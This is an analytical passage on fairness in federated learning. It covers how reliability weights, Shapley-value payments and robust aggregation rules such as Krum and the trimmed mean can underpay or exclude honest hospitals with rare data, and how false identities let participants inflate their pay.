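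The tests included honest participants with uneven data but did not examine those with rare data separately. Each test had 90 honest participants and ten who made false reports. When everyone had similar data, the server removed all ten dishonest participants and nobody else at every threshold. With uneven data, the average results were as follows.

| Data | Reliability threshold | Honest participants removed | Liars remaining |
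|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.07 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Digits | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Clothing images | 0.07 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Clothing images | 0.10 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Census records | 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Census records | 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Census records | 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 |

No tested threshold removed all the liars without also removing honest participants. On the census records, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 removed the last 1.4 liars but also 5.1 honest participants. Raising it to 0.30 removed only more honest participants, bringing their share of all those removed to half. A server operator would have trouble finding the best threshold, because counting these errors requires knowing who is lying.

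## When does a reliability weight make payment unfair?

A threshold either keeps a participant or removes it. A milder method keeps everyone but multiplies each contribution score by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, so the server pays less to participants it trusts less. A dishonest participant then earns little, and an honest one whom the server misjudges loses only part of its pay, though in a small federation that part can be more than a third.

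### How C's pay falls from 6 to 3.85

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have a reward of 20 to divide, and their Shapley values are 7, 7 and 6. The server gives A and B a reliability weight of 0.9 each but C only 0.5, because C's rare data make its updates differ from the average.

Gaps like this arise easily. *Cost-TrustFL* (2025) makes a participant's reputation proportional to the length of its final-layer update multiplied by the cosine score, counting negative cosines as zero. In the earlier example with two-parameter updates, C's reputation would again be half of A's. It would be a quarter of A's if the group had four hospitals like A, and a ninth if it had nine. C's reputation therefore falls as its data become rarer, which may be when the group needs them most.

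| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
| Reliability | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | |
| Value × reliability | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 15.6 |
| Rescaled to 20 | 8.08 | 8.08 | 3.85 | 20 |

Without rescaling, 4.4 of the 20 is left over. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya list budget balance among the principles every reward strategy should follow. If the server's operator keeps the remainder, it earns more by rating participants lower. Rescaling removes this incentive but moves money from C to the other hospitals. C loses 36% of its pay, while A and B each gain about 15% without contributing more.

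After rescaling, each participant's pay is

payᵢ = φᵢ × rᵢ / r̄

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value, rᵢ is the reliability, and r̄ is the group's average reliability, weighted by Shapley value. In the example r̄ is 15.6/20 = 0.78, so C receives 0.5/0.78, or 64%, of its Shapley value. Only differences in reliability affect payment, so if all three hospitals were rated 0.5, each would receive exactly its Shapley value. The reliability weight is therefore harmless among honest participants with similar ratings, but it underpays anyone whose rating is below average for reasons unrelated to honesty or usefulness.

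### What happens to the axioms

Without rescaling, the payments fail the efficiency axiom because they don't add up to 20. They still satisfy additivity as long as the ratings stay fixed. As with the leave-one-out scores, rescaling restores efficiency but breaks additivity, so pay then depends on how the group keeps its accounts.

Suppose the 20 comes from two uses of the model. One is worth 12 and depends only on A's and B's data, so the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C. The other is worth 8 and depends mainly on C's data, with Shapley values of 1, 1 and 6. If the group applies the weights and rescales separately for each use, C receives nothing from the first and 5 from the second. If it pools the money first, C receives only 3.85, so A and B would prefer pooling while C would prefer separate calculations.

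Symmetry fails whenever two equal contributors have different reliability ratings. A and B have equally good data, but if a network fault had lowered B's rating to 0.6, the rescaled payments would be 9.33 to A, 6.22 to B and 4.44 to C. Only the null-player axiom holds in every version, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

The weight also has the odd effect of reducing the fine for participants that harm the model, and it reduces the fine most for the least reliable ones. Suppose a fourth hospital, D, has a Shapley value of −2, so that the group's model is worth 18 and D owes the others 2 before weighting. With a reliability of 0.9, D would owe 1.8. With a reliability of 0.1, it would owe only 0.2.

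*FedCoin* (2020), a blockchain payment system, avoids fines. It divides the training payment among participants with positive Shapley values, in proportion to those values. With 18 to divide, A, B and C would receive 6.3, 6.3 and 5.4, and D would receive nothing. A bad record can no longer reduce a fine, but the honest hospitals pay for the damage D did. A federation that can collect fines could instead apply the reliability weight to positive scores only.

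### The weighted Shapley value

Game theory has an older way of treating participants unequally. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and *On Weighted Shapley Values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) gave it an axiomatic basis. The method applies the weights inside the calculation, to the gains and losses that participants produce jointly.

In the example, the joint amounts are the loss of 8 from the overlap between A and B and the extra 2 from combining C with either of them. The ordinary Shapley value splits each amount equally. The weighted value splits each in proportion to the members' weights, so A gets 1.29 and C gets 0.71 of their extra 2, and B and C split theirs the same way. A and B still split the loss of 8 equally because their weights are equal.

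| Rule | A | B | C | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7 | 7 | 6 | |
| Weighted Shapley value | 7.29 | 7.29 | 5.43 | 10% |
| Multiplied and rescaled | 8.08 | 8.08 | 3.85 | 36% |

C loses much less because the weight doesn't affect the 4 points its data are worth on their own. Even if its weight fell almost to zero, C would still receive about 4, whereas simple multiplication would leave it with almost nothing.

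The weighted value keeps efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom. Kalai and Samet prove that only weighted values satisfy these three axioms together with two further conditions. The first is that nobody has negative pay if adding members never lowers a group's value. The second is that partners who are useless unless all of them take part can collect their pay as a unit and divide it among themselves without changing anyone's share. Nowak and Radzik (1995) also derived the value for given weights, keeping the other classical axioms but replacing symmetry with the requirement that two participants who are useless without each other are paid in proportion to their weights.

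When data overlap, the weighted value can reward a participant for being less reliable, even though it seems the better way to reward reliability. Suppose B's rating falls to 0.6 while A's stays at 0.9 and C's at 0.5. The overlap causes a loss of 8, and A now bears 4.8 of it because A has the higher weight. The payments become 6.49 to A, 7.89 to B and 5.62 to C, so B earns more than A for the same data because B is less reliable.

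This happens because, in Kalai and Samet's description, participants with higher weights tend to join later, and a late arrival adds little if the group already has its data. A second family of values, which they recommend for sharing costs, reverses the joining orders. It would pay A more than B, but with the original ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 it would give C 6.57, more than C gets without any weights. Participants' data in federated learning usually partly overlap and partly complement each other, so neither family consistently pays more for a better record.

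The axioms also don't determine the weights. Kalai and Samet suggest basing them on bargaining ability, patience or past experience, and they show that size can be a suitable weight when each player represents a group of people. A federation could weight its members by size if one represented five clinics and another represented one. A rating that measures similarity to the average update is harder to justify as a weight.

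### The double penalty

These calculations assume that the rating leaves the Shapley values at 7, 7 and 6, but in many schemes it changes them. *Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, lists schemes that use a participant's reputation to weight its update in the average, to decide whether to select it for a round, and to set its reward or punishment. When a server uses the same number to weight updates and to set rewards, a low rating reduces the participant's influence on the model and therefore its measured contribution, which the payment formula then reduces again.

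Suppose C's lower influence halves what it adds to every group. The full group's model is then worth 16 instead of 20, and the Shapley values are 6.5, 6.5 and 3. Multiplying by reliability and rescaling to 16 gives payments of 7.09, 7.09 and 1.82. C has lost 70% of its original pay. Although the model has lost a fifth of its value, A and B earn slightly more than their original 7, so they have no financial reason to object.

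The reduction usually won't be exactly proportional. A few rounds with C's data may be enough for the model to learn a rare disease, and C's measured contribution would then fall by less than half. Selection could make it fall further, since a hospital that the server rarely selects has few chances to contribute.

*Secure-CHG* (2026) adds reputation to the averaging weight instead of multiplying:

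weight = current contribution + λ × (reputation − average reputation)

The setting λ determines how much reputation counts. The differences from the average reputation add up to zero, so the weights need no rescaling. If the current contributions of A, B and C are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, their reputations are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and λ is 0.5, the weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.17. The formula protects a participant with a good record against one poor round, as its designers intended. But the deduction for a poor reputation is the same however much a participant contributes, so it removes a larger share of a small contributor's weight. C loses 44% of its weight here, and with λ above about 1.1 its weight would be negative.

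A federation can keep reliability weights from lowering contribution scores by using one set of weights to build the model and another to measure contributions. The server would combine updates cautiously, but calculate scores from stored updates as if every hospital had its normal influence. C's score would then stay at 6. The scores would add up to 20 while the actual model was worth 16, so without any reliability weight on pay, the hospitals' payments would be scaled down to 5.6, 5.6 and 4.8. All three would share the loss from the cautious weighting. This method requires extra model tests, and it is safe only if the server has good enough test data to tell a useful unusual update from a harmful one.

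### When a discount is justified

One defence of reliability weights is that contribution scores are uncertain. If there is a 50% chance that C's score is genuine, and a fake contribution is worth nothing, a score of 6 has an expected worth of 3. This reasoning is sound on an open platform where anyone can register and fake a score. It is much weaker when the server has tested an update on trustworthy data and found that it improves the model, because the improvement is real whoever sent it.

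If the uncertainty comes from random variation instead of fraud, multiplying the score by its reliability is usually the wrong correction. The standard statistical method moves an uncertain score towards the value expected before measurement. For hospitals that a federation has already vetted, a natural expected value is the group average, 6.67. With a reliability of 0.5, C's corrected score would be 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6.67 = 6.33, so C would earn slightly more than its measured score. Multiplying by reliability gives the same result only when an unknown participant is expected to contribute nothing.

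Another defence is deterrence. A score from one round can miss an attacker who behaves well most of the time. According to the survey *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023), the FIFL scheme combines current contribution with a record of past conduct and was the first profit-sharing method to work with such unstable attackers. In *Privacy-Preserving Blockchain-Based Federated Learning for IoT Devices* (2019), the pay for each accepted update equals the sender's reputation, so misconduct reduces later earnings. But the punishment can be light. A malicious update lowers the reputation of a participant above the threshold by one point, so someone earning 50 per round would earn 49 in the next.

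For a penalty to deter misconduct, it has to depend on what the participant does. Let p be the chance that the server lowers a participant's rating after it cheats, q the chance that the server does so after honest work, and L the pay lost. Cheating then increases the expected loss by

(p − q) × L

Suppose p is 0.8 for everyone and L is 10. Hospital A's honest updates look normal, so its q might be 0.05, which gives a deterrent of 7.5. C's honest updates look suspicious, so its q might be 0.7, which gives a deterrent of only 1. The server could raise C's deterrent to 7.5 by increasing L to 75, but C would then lose 52.5 on average for honest work. Heavier penalties are therefore a poor substitute for better detection, and they do the most harm to participants the server most often misjudges.

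Dependability can also be a contribution in itself. A hospital that misses deadlines delays everyone, and one that drops out may leave the model without cases the others were counting on. A payment for dependability is fair if it is based on attendance and punctuality, which C can provide as easily as A, and if the contribution score hasn't already counted them. If a hospital adds 0.6 points in each round it attends and attends five of ten rounds, its score is already 3 instead of 6. Multiplying by an attendance rate of 0.5 would reduce this to 1.5 and penalize the hospital twice for the same absences.

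MURIM, by Madabushi and colleagues, pays each participant the sum of three terms, one each for contribution, speed and reliability, so a low reliability rating can't reduce the pay for contribution. This breaks the null-player axiom, since a fast and reliable participant earns something even if its data add nothing, but a federation may reasonably decide to pay for dependability as well as data. The reliability rating itself can still fall sharply, because MURIM multiplies the results of its speed and privacy-noise checks. An uncertain result on either check counts as 0.5, so a participant with two uncertain results in a round gets 0.25 for that round, and one that fails either check gets zero.

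### Three published formulas

Payment schemes that use the word "reputation" don't all have this conflict. Tang and Yu (2025), in *Reputation-aware Revenue Allocation for Auction-based Federated Learning*, describe marketplaces that compete to attract data owners, and the reputation in their formula belongs to the marketplace. Each marketplace decides what share of its revenue to pass on to all its owners together:

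share = (last payout + change in number of owners − ρ − regret) / current revenue

The setting ρ expresses how much the marketplace values profit, and "regret" grows when the marketplace pays owners more but still loses them. Owners receive 44.9% of the revenue if last period's payout was 40, five owners have joined, ρ is 0.1, regret is zero and revenue is 100. The formula doesn't determine how the owners divide this payout. If they used Shapley values, C would receive 30% of it whatever the marketplace's reputation.

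In this system, participants rate the payer instead of the payer rating them, but this may not protect C. Owners count as satisfied when they earn at least their own past average across marketplaces, so a hospital that every marketplace had always underpaid would give a good rating to a payer that underpaid it just as much.

*Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (2025) applies a reliability weight by multiplying each participant's contribution by a record of its behaviour. Reputation also determines how much of the participant's pay depends on its stake and how much on its contribution. The multiplication alone breaks symmetry, because equal contributions can earn different amounts. Paying for stakes also breaks symmetry, and may reward a participant that adds nothing to the model.

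The simulations included attackers who faked high contributions, contributed nothing, or switched between the two at random. Attackers who fake high contributions should be the hardest of these for such a formula to punish. Participants start with a reputation score of 100, and a behaviour record can't reduce pay until it has registered misbehaviour, so an attacker who fakes a high contribution from the start could at first earn more than an honest participant.

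*SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) forecasts passenger numbers at high-speed railway stations. It includes data quality in the value function, along with the ability to predict rare events and the diversity of the group's data, rather than using an outside multiplier. An exact Shapley value of this combined function would satisfy all four axioms.

The quality of a participant's data depends partly on "label credibility", which falls as its labels differ more from the shared model's predictions:

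credibility = e^(−γ × average squared difference)

Suppose γ is 2 and the average squared difference is 0.05 for A and B and 0.35 for C. Their credibilities are then about 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, which are also the hospitals' quality ratings if the data have no other faults. A group's quality is 1 minus the product of its members' shortfalls from 1, so A and C together have a quality of 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A group's diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between its members. Suppose also that A and B have identical data summaries, which gives a similarity of 1, and that C's summary is unrelated to theirs, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The rare-event part still divides credit in the ratio 7 : 7 : 6.

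| Part of the value function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-event prediction | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.300 |
| Diversity | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.278 |
| Quality | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.185 |
| Equal mix of the three, scaled to 20 | 6.72 | 6.72 | 6.55 |

C loses much of the credit in one row because of its low quality rating, but it earns five-sixths of the diversity credit and ends with more than 6. Including reliability in the value function therefore limits C's loss and lets other terms offset it. But a federation that gave most of the weight to quality would underpay C again.

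The double penalty remains, however. A group of validators, rather than a central server, combines the updates. The validators replace negative scores with zero, then use the scores to set each participant's influence on the next model. The scores also affect the validators' vote on whether to admit a participant to the round, and only admitted participants receive the new model. If C's influence shrinks, the model may stay poor at predicting C's rare cases, so C's correct labels continue to look wrong and its credibility stays low.

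Zhao and colleagues' experiments can't show how often this happens, because they measure the model's accuracy, its prediction error and the time needed, not what honest participants with rare data would earn. On the railway data, accuracy fell only from 90.9% when 10% of participants sent updates trained on wrong labels to 89.4% when 90% did. But the theoretical guarantee of robustness assumes that participants with higher scores tend to make larger true contributions, and that assumption may not hold for a hospital like C.

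## Which honest participants lose from defences against attack?

A low reliability weight reduces an honest hospital's pay. Robust aggregation can also remove the hospital's influence on the model, so its patients may be worse off.

### Krum, median, trimmed mean and Zeno

Plain averaging gives no protection against a determined attacker. In the first example, hospitals A, B and C returned 2.4, 2.1 and 1.0 for one parameter, and C's weight was 0.1. If C wanted the new value to be 100, it could return 979.3. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single attacker can do this to any weighted average, and proposes a rule called Krum as a replacement.

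Suppose two more hospitals, E and F, join and return 2.2 and 2.25. All five have equal weight, and the server expects one attacker.

| Rule | What the server does | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Averages all five values | 1.99 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 2.20 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | 2.18 |
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | 2.20 |
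| Multi-Krum | Averages the four updates with the best Krum scores | 2.24 |

The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum compares whole updates. A participant's Krum score is the sum of the squared distances from its update to the n − g − 2 nearest others (two here), where n is the number of participants and g is the number of attackers the server expects. E has the lowest score, 0.0125, so the server keeps E's update. C scores 2.65. Engineers often prefer Multi-Krum because it works better in practice. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

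Under the four robust rules, C could have returned −1,000 without changing the result. The rules are meant to limit a saboteur's influence in this way, but they also limit the influence of an honest hospital with rare patients.

Zeno scores each update by how much it reduces the model's error on trusted data held by the server, minus a penalty for the update's size. It then discards the g lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. C's update could be kept if the trusted data include its rare disease. But Zeno discards g updates in every round, even if all participants are honest, and these are likely to come from the participants whose patients least resemble the server's sample.

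### Why rare data look like an attack

Blanchard and colleagues' proof assumes that honest updates differ only by chance, as they would if every participant drew its examples from the same population. This assumption fails when the participants are hospitals that treat different kinds of patients.

The problem is not specific to Krum. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use a standard definition of robustness. A rule tolerates g attackers if its result stays close to the average of every possible group of n − g participants:

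squared distance from the group's average ≤ κ × variance within the group

A lower constant κ means a better rule. If n − g participants send the same update, those updates have zero variance, so the result must equal that update, whatever the other g participants send. In the earlier example with two parameters, A and B sent (1, 0) and C sent (0, 1). Any rule that tolerates one attacker in this sense must return (1, 0) and ignore C.

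Real updates are never identical, so the loss of influence is usually only partial. But *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that an attacker's update is harder to detect when the honest updates differ more from one another. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that robustness is impossible without some limit on how much honest participants' data differ.

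Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, built a small example with six honest participants and no attacker. The model had to learn to output 1 if either of two inputs was 1. Five participants had similar data, and the sixth had a case that the others lacked. Without a defence, the model was always right. With either Krum or the trimmed mean, the model was right on all of the five participants' data but only 50% of the sixth's.

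They argue that no test for unusual updates could accept the sixth participant and still reject every attack. The same update would have been sabotage if the federation had wanted the model to treat the rare case differently, and the server would have received exactly the same numbers. Testing an update's effect instead also has a weakness, because an update that teaches the model something new may make it temporarily worse. In another example, they tried a defence that rejects updates that make the model less fair, and it cut accuracy on the minority participant's data from 100% to 75%.

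### False alarms when attackers are rare

Even an accurate detector can flag more honest participants than attackers if there are few attackers. Suppose 5 of 100 participants are attackers, and a detector catches 90% of attackers but also flags 5% of honest participants. On average it flags 4.5 attackers and 4.75 honest participants, so about 51% of those it flags are honest. With one attacker among the 100, about 85% would be honest.

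Real detectors can have much higher false-alarm rates. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) compared nine of them on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 participants and uneven data. With no attack, the detector FLAME flagged 43% of participants, FLTrust flagged 18%, and DeepSight flagged almost none. But under one attack by 30 participants, DeepSight flagged 12% of honest participants and missed 12% of attackers.

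At those rates, about 24% of the participants that DeepSight flags are honest. If there were only five attackers and the rates stayed the same, 72% of flagged participants would be honest. Tests in which almost a third of participants are attackers therefore make flags look more reliable than they would be in a federation with few attackers. Partly because of such mistakes, the study's server ignores flagged participants for one round instead of removing them permanently.

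False alarms are also unlikely to affect all honest participants equally. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and Bouchenak in which robust methods filtered out honest participants with statistically rare data, particularly those representing minority groups.

### Which hospitals lose influence

The best evidence on real institutions comes from Malkani, whose study used three medical datasets with their natural divisions: heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer survival data from six regions, and skin images from six centres. It compared plain averaging with seven robust rules in 54,214 training runs. Besides the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum, the robust rules were:

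- Bulyan, which uses Krum to select several updates and then takes a trimmed mean.
- The geometric median, which finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.
- Centred clipping, which shortens updates that are too far from a reference point and then averages them all. In the five-hospital example, with a reference of 2.2 and a limit of 0.3, C's value would count as 1.9 and the result would be 2.17.

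Several rules don't work in such small groups. Krum and Multi-Krum need at least five participants to tolerate one attacker, and Bulyan needs seven, so no group could use Bulyan. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean is the same as the median, and no robust rule can tolerate two attackers.

Malkani first ran the rules with only honest hospitals, though the server was set up for one attacker. The table shows which hospital had the least influence under the unweighted median. A relative influence of 1 means the hospital had as much influence as under plain averaging.

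| Data | Least influential | Share of training data | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Switzerland | 6.2% | 0.49 |
| Breast cancer | South | 18.0% | 0.64 |
| Skin images | Centre 0 | 53.4% | 0.48 |

The smallest hospital lost most in one group, and the largest lost most in another. Both tended to send updates that were far from the combined update. Protecting small participants would therefore not be enough, because a defence can also discount the participant with the most data.

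Participants that lose influence don't always get a worse model. On the heart data, the median raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 72.8%, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital rose from 66.6% to 69.8%. On the skin images, the median reduced average accuracy across the lesion classes from 49.6% to 44.3%. The smallest skin centre gained influence under the geometric median, and accuracy on its own patients rose from 76.6% to 91.3%.

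Krum did the most damage, because it uses a single hospital's update in each round. On the cancer data, it chose Canada, which had only 40 training patients, 4.4 times as often as an equal share. The model's score for ranking patients by survival fell from 82.0 to 69.0. On the skin images, Krum's accuracy was 23.2%. Centred clipping reached 49.4%, almost the same as plain averaging, probably because it limits unusual updates without discarding them.

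When one hospital did attack, robust rules helped on two of the three datasets. On the cancer data, plain averaging with equal weights lost 8.8 points, while the robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9. On the skin images, plain averaging lost 9.4 points and the robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5. On the heart data, the unweighted robust rules were about as accurate as plain averaging.

One subtle attack, in which the attacker kept its update within the normal spread of honest ones, did more harm with a defence than without. On the heart data, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points with the median defence but hardly changed with plain averaging.

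### When data size gives one hospital control

Weighting hospitals by data size usually improves average accuracy, but it can be dangerous when combined with a median. The weighted median is the value at which the weights, added in order from the lowest value, reach half the total. In the first example, A had 60% of the records, so the weighted median would be A's value, 2.4, whatever B and C returned.

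Centre 0 had more than half of the skin-image training data, so the weighted median and weighted geometric median effectively copied its update and discarded the other five. At centre 1, accuracy on local patients fell from 74.3% under weighted averaging to 43.1%. The five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the federation, so they gained almost nothing from taking part.

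A small hospital can lose all its influence even if no hospital has a majority of the weight. Under the weighted median, Switzerland had no influence on the heart model because its 6.2% of the weight could never create a majority. Combined with any one other hospital, it has at most 47.1%, and any two other hospitals already have more than half without it. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8% under the weighted median, compared with 63.0% under weighted averaging.

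Malkani recommends ignoring data size when filtering updates. The server can treat all hospitals equally when selecting updates and then weight the remaining ones by data size, or it can use unweighted centred clipping.

### Attack damage and missing data

When a large hospital attacks, the federation also loses the honest data that hospital would have contributed. To separate the two effects, Malkani repeated each run without the attacking hospital, with the others training on the same batches of examples as before. The drop in accuracy from the normal run to this one is due to the missing data, and any further drop in the attacked run is due to the attack.

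| Attacking hospital and rule | Points lost from missing data | Points lost from attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (heart), median | 19.1 | −0.3 |
| Centre 0 (skin), median | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Centre 0 (skin), weighted median | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Centre 0 (skin), plain averaging | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Northeast (cancer), plain averaging | 3.8 | 18.8 |

In the first row, the median blocked the attack, and the drop of almost 19 points in accuracy came entirely from Cleveland's missing data. The weighted median failed on the skin images because it copied the attacker's update.

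These results come from only three datasets and simple models, and the cancer test data contain only 32 deaths. The finding that a hospital with more than half the weight gains control is more general, because it follows from the definition of a weighted median.

### How Krum can reward bad labels

A robust rule can also distort payments. Pejo and colleagues gave five participants similar CIFAR-10 photographs but replaced a rising share of their labels with random ones. They then calculated a cosine-based score for each participant. The scores add up to 1, so they can serve as shares of a payment.

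| Random labels | Plain averaging | Zeno | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 0.211 | 0.188 |
| 25% | 0.213 | 0.217 | 0.190 |
| 50% | 0.206 | 0.212 | 0.192 |
| 75% | 0.193 | 0.190 | 0.219 |
| 100% | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.212 |

Under plain averaging, participants with cleaner labels scored higher. Under Krum, the participant with perfect labels scored lowest and the one with 75% random labels scored highest. If the group split €1,000 according to these scores, the first would receive €188 and the second €219. The scores varied by only a few thousandths over ten repeats, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

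Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum had trouble choosing the "lesser evil" when nearly everyone's data were partly bad. Group size may also have mattered. They tuned Krum for two attackers, and if they used the same setting here, n − g − 2 was 1. The server would then have compared each participant only with its nearest neighbour and chosen one of the closest pair, even if both had bad labels. Krum's guarantee for two attackers requires at least seven participants, so this experiment shows the risk of using it in too small a group.

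Pejo and colleagues also report a weaker result, from a test in which one of the five participants deliberately used wrong labels. Its average GTG-Shapley score was 0.192 under plain averaging, 0.198 under Krum and 0.210 under Zeno. They suggest that the robust rules made the attacker look less harmful by limiting its effect. This is plausible, but each score varied by about 0.04 in either direction, so the increase is within the noise.

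### The price of expecting too many attackers

Most robust rules need an estimate of the number of attackers. Chen and colleagues studied what happens when this guess, g, differs from the true number, f. If the guess is too low, the error can be unlimited. If it is high enough, the constant κ in the definition of robustness cannot be smaller than

g / (n − f − g)

The reason is the same one that excluded C. Suppose all ten participants are honest, six send 0, four send 1, and the server expects four attackers. The rule must return 0 because six participants agree. The true average is 0.4, so the squared error is 0.16. The variance is 0.24, and 0.16/0.24 is 0.67, which matches the formula.

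| Guess, with ten honest participants | Smallest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.67 |

The minimum error is this number multiplied by the variance among honest updates, so assuming that more participants are dishonest does the most harm when honest participants have very different data. Chen and colleagues tested this with 16 honest participants, the CIFAR-10 photographs and a trimmed mean. Raising the assumed number of dishonest participants from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from 65.6% to 43.4% when the data were very uneven, but only from 80.2% to 77.9% when they were similar.

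Underestimating the number of attackers was worse than overestimating it. With four attackers and very uneven data, a correct guess gave 54.6% accuracy, while guesses from 0 to 3 gave about 10%, no better than chance. A server that doesn't know the number of attackers therefore has good reason to guess high, and honest participants with unusual data bear most of the resulting harm. Small groups can tolerate less overestimation, since expecting one attacker gives a minimum κ of 0.01 with 100 honest participants but 0.33 with four.

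Newer rules may reduce the problem. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rule that stays robust when the server has only an estimate of the number of attackers. But no rule that meets the definition above can avoid the minimum error.

### Who should pay for a wrongful exclusion?

According to *Fairness in Federated Learning*, a wrongly accused participant can lose its reputation, its place in later projects and its pay. The paper also raises the question of whether excluding an honest participant does more harm than missing an attacker.

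Malkani's figures allow a rough answer for the shared model. Let D be the accuracy lost when an honest hospital's data are missing, and A the damage if an attacker stays. Excluding a suspect is better on average only if the chance that it is an attacker is greater than

D / (D + A)

Under plain averaging, this threshold is about 17% for the Northeast region in the cancer data and 55% for centre 0 in the skin images. In the base-rate example, 49% of flagged participants were attackers, which is above the first threshold but below the second. On that evidence, a server should exclude Northeast but keep centre 0. If it used a single threshold for every participant, it would get one of these decisions wrong.

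This calculation leaves out the excluded hospital's patients. When Malkani left Hungary out of the heart federation, accuracy on Hungary's own patients fell by 34.4 points under one rule. Accuracy for one skin centre fell by 42.0 points when that centre was left out. Both figures compare shared models trained with and without the excluded site's data. A hospital with enough records could limit the loss by training its own model.

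The argument for compensation is that the group benefits from the defence, so it should pay for its mistakes. If every participant in the base-rate example normally earns 100, replacing the lost pay of the 4.75 honest participants costs 475, or less than 5 per member. But the server doesn't know which of the accused are honest. Paying all 9.25 of them would cost 925, of which attackers would get 450. Such payments would also give people without useful data a reason to send strange updates and collect the money.

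Compensation therefore depends on an appeal. An independent auditor could visit the hospital, check a sample of its labels and test its update on local patient records, without any data leaving the building. This would be practical for a few hospitals bound by a contract, but not for millions of phones. An attacker could appeal too, but would have to show the auditor real data and a training run that produces the update it sent.

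Some systems let participants who come under suspicion regain trust automatically. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a method that tracks how participants' training errors change over time. It temporarily reduces the influence of those with suspicious changes and restores it if their behaviour is stable. Under attack, a model trained this way reached 84% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 41% for plain averaging. Since the method doesn't compare participants' updates with each other, a hospital with unusual patients but steady training might avoid suspicion.

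A third option is to share the loss without deciding who is honest, by scaling down everyone's pay as in the earlier division of 5.6, 5.6 and 4.8. The best argument for this is that it gives A and B a reason to ask whether a high guess is realistic, because their own pay also falls when the defence discards useful data. They have little reason to ask if they can set the guess and only C loses pay. The drawback is that an attacker would be paid as well, so sharing the loss suits a group that has already checked its members.

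Neither compensation nor shared loss would help C's patients if the model still hadn't learned their disease. A hospital federation therefore has more reason to spend money on appeals, which can bring C's data back into training, than on compensation for excluding it.

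## Does a fair payment rule invite cheating?

A participant can raise its pay even when the server measures every contribution perfectly. Suppose A and B hold identical data, and a model trained on either copy, or on both, is worth 12. Under the Shapley value, each is paid 6. If A registers a second account and enters the same data again, the model is still worth 12, but there are now three accounts. Each account joins first in a third of all possible orders and adds 12 when it does, so each gets 4. A now collects 8 in total, and B's pay falls to 4.

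Symmetry and efficiency together cause this. Symmetry requires equal pay for the three accounts, because they add the same amount to every group. Efficiency requires the payments to add up to 12, even though the third account improved nothing. The null-player axiom doesn't exclude the extra account, because that account would produce the full value if it joined first. If A runs k accounts, it collects 12k/(k + 1), which is 9 with three accounts and 10.8 with nine. The Shapley axioms make the false account profitable here, although Geimer and colleagues call them particularly important where dishonest parties might join as several participants.

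Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, use a similar example and prove that if sellers are anonymous, no payment rule can both pay out the full value and ensure that nobody gains by copying. A rule that doesn't know who owns the three identical accounts has to treat them alike, so if it pays out all 12, each gets 4.

### Splitting data without copying it

A participant can cheat without duplicating records. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider two participants, A and B, whose data are useful only in combination. If the combination is worth 12, each earns 6 under the Shapley value. If A then splits its data between two accounts, so that the model is worthless without all three, each account earns 4 and A gets 8. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can pay every account its exact Shapley value and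 also prevent participants from gaining through false identities.

The gain is larger in larger groups. If n participants are all indispensable and one of them splits into k accounts, its pay is multiplied by

nk / (n + k − 1)

A second account raises A's pay by a third when there are two participants and by 82% when there are ten. A registration fee can remove the profit, but it has to grow with the group. If each participant normally earns 6, the fee per extra account must be above 2 with two participants and above 4.9 with ten.

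A participant can earn more by splitting its data across accounts, even when everyone's data are interchangeable. *Mechanism for Collaborative Federated Learning* (Qi and Zhu, 2024) studies models whose value depends only on the total number of records, where each further record adds less. Suppose a model is worth 6 with one batch of records, 9 with two, 11 with three and 12 with four. If A and B have two batches each, they earn 6 each. If A registers its two batches under separate accounts, A earns 6.33 in total and B earns 5.67. A gains because the first batch adds the most value, and splitting raises A's chance of supplying it from one in two to two in three.

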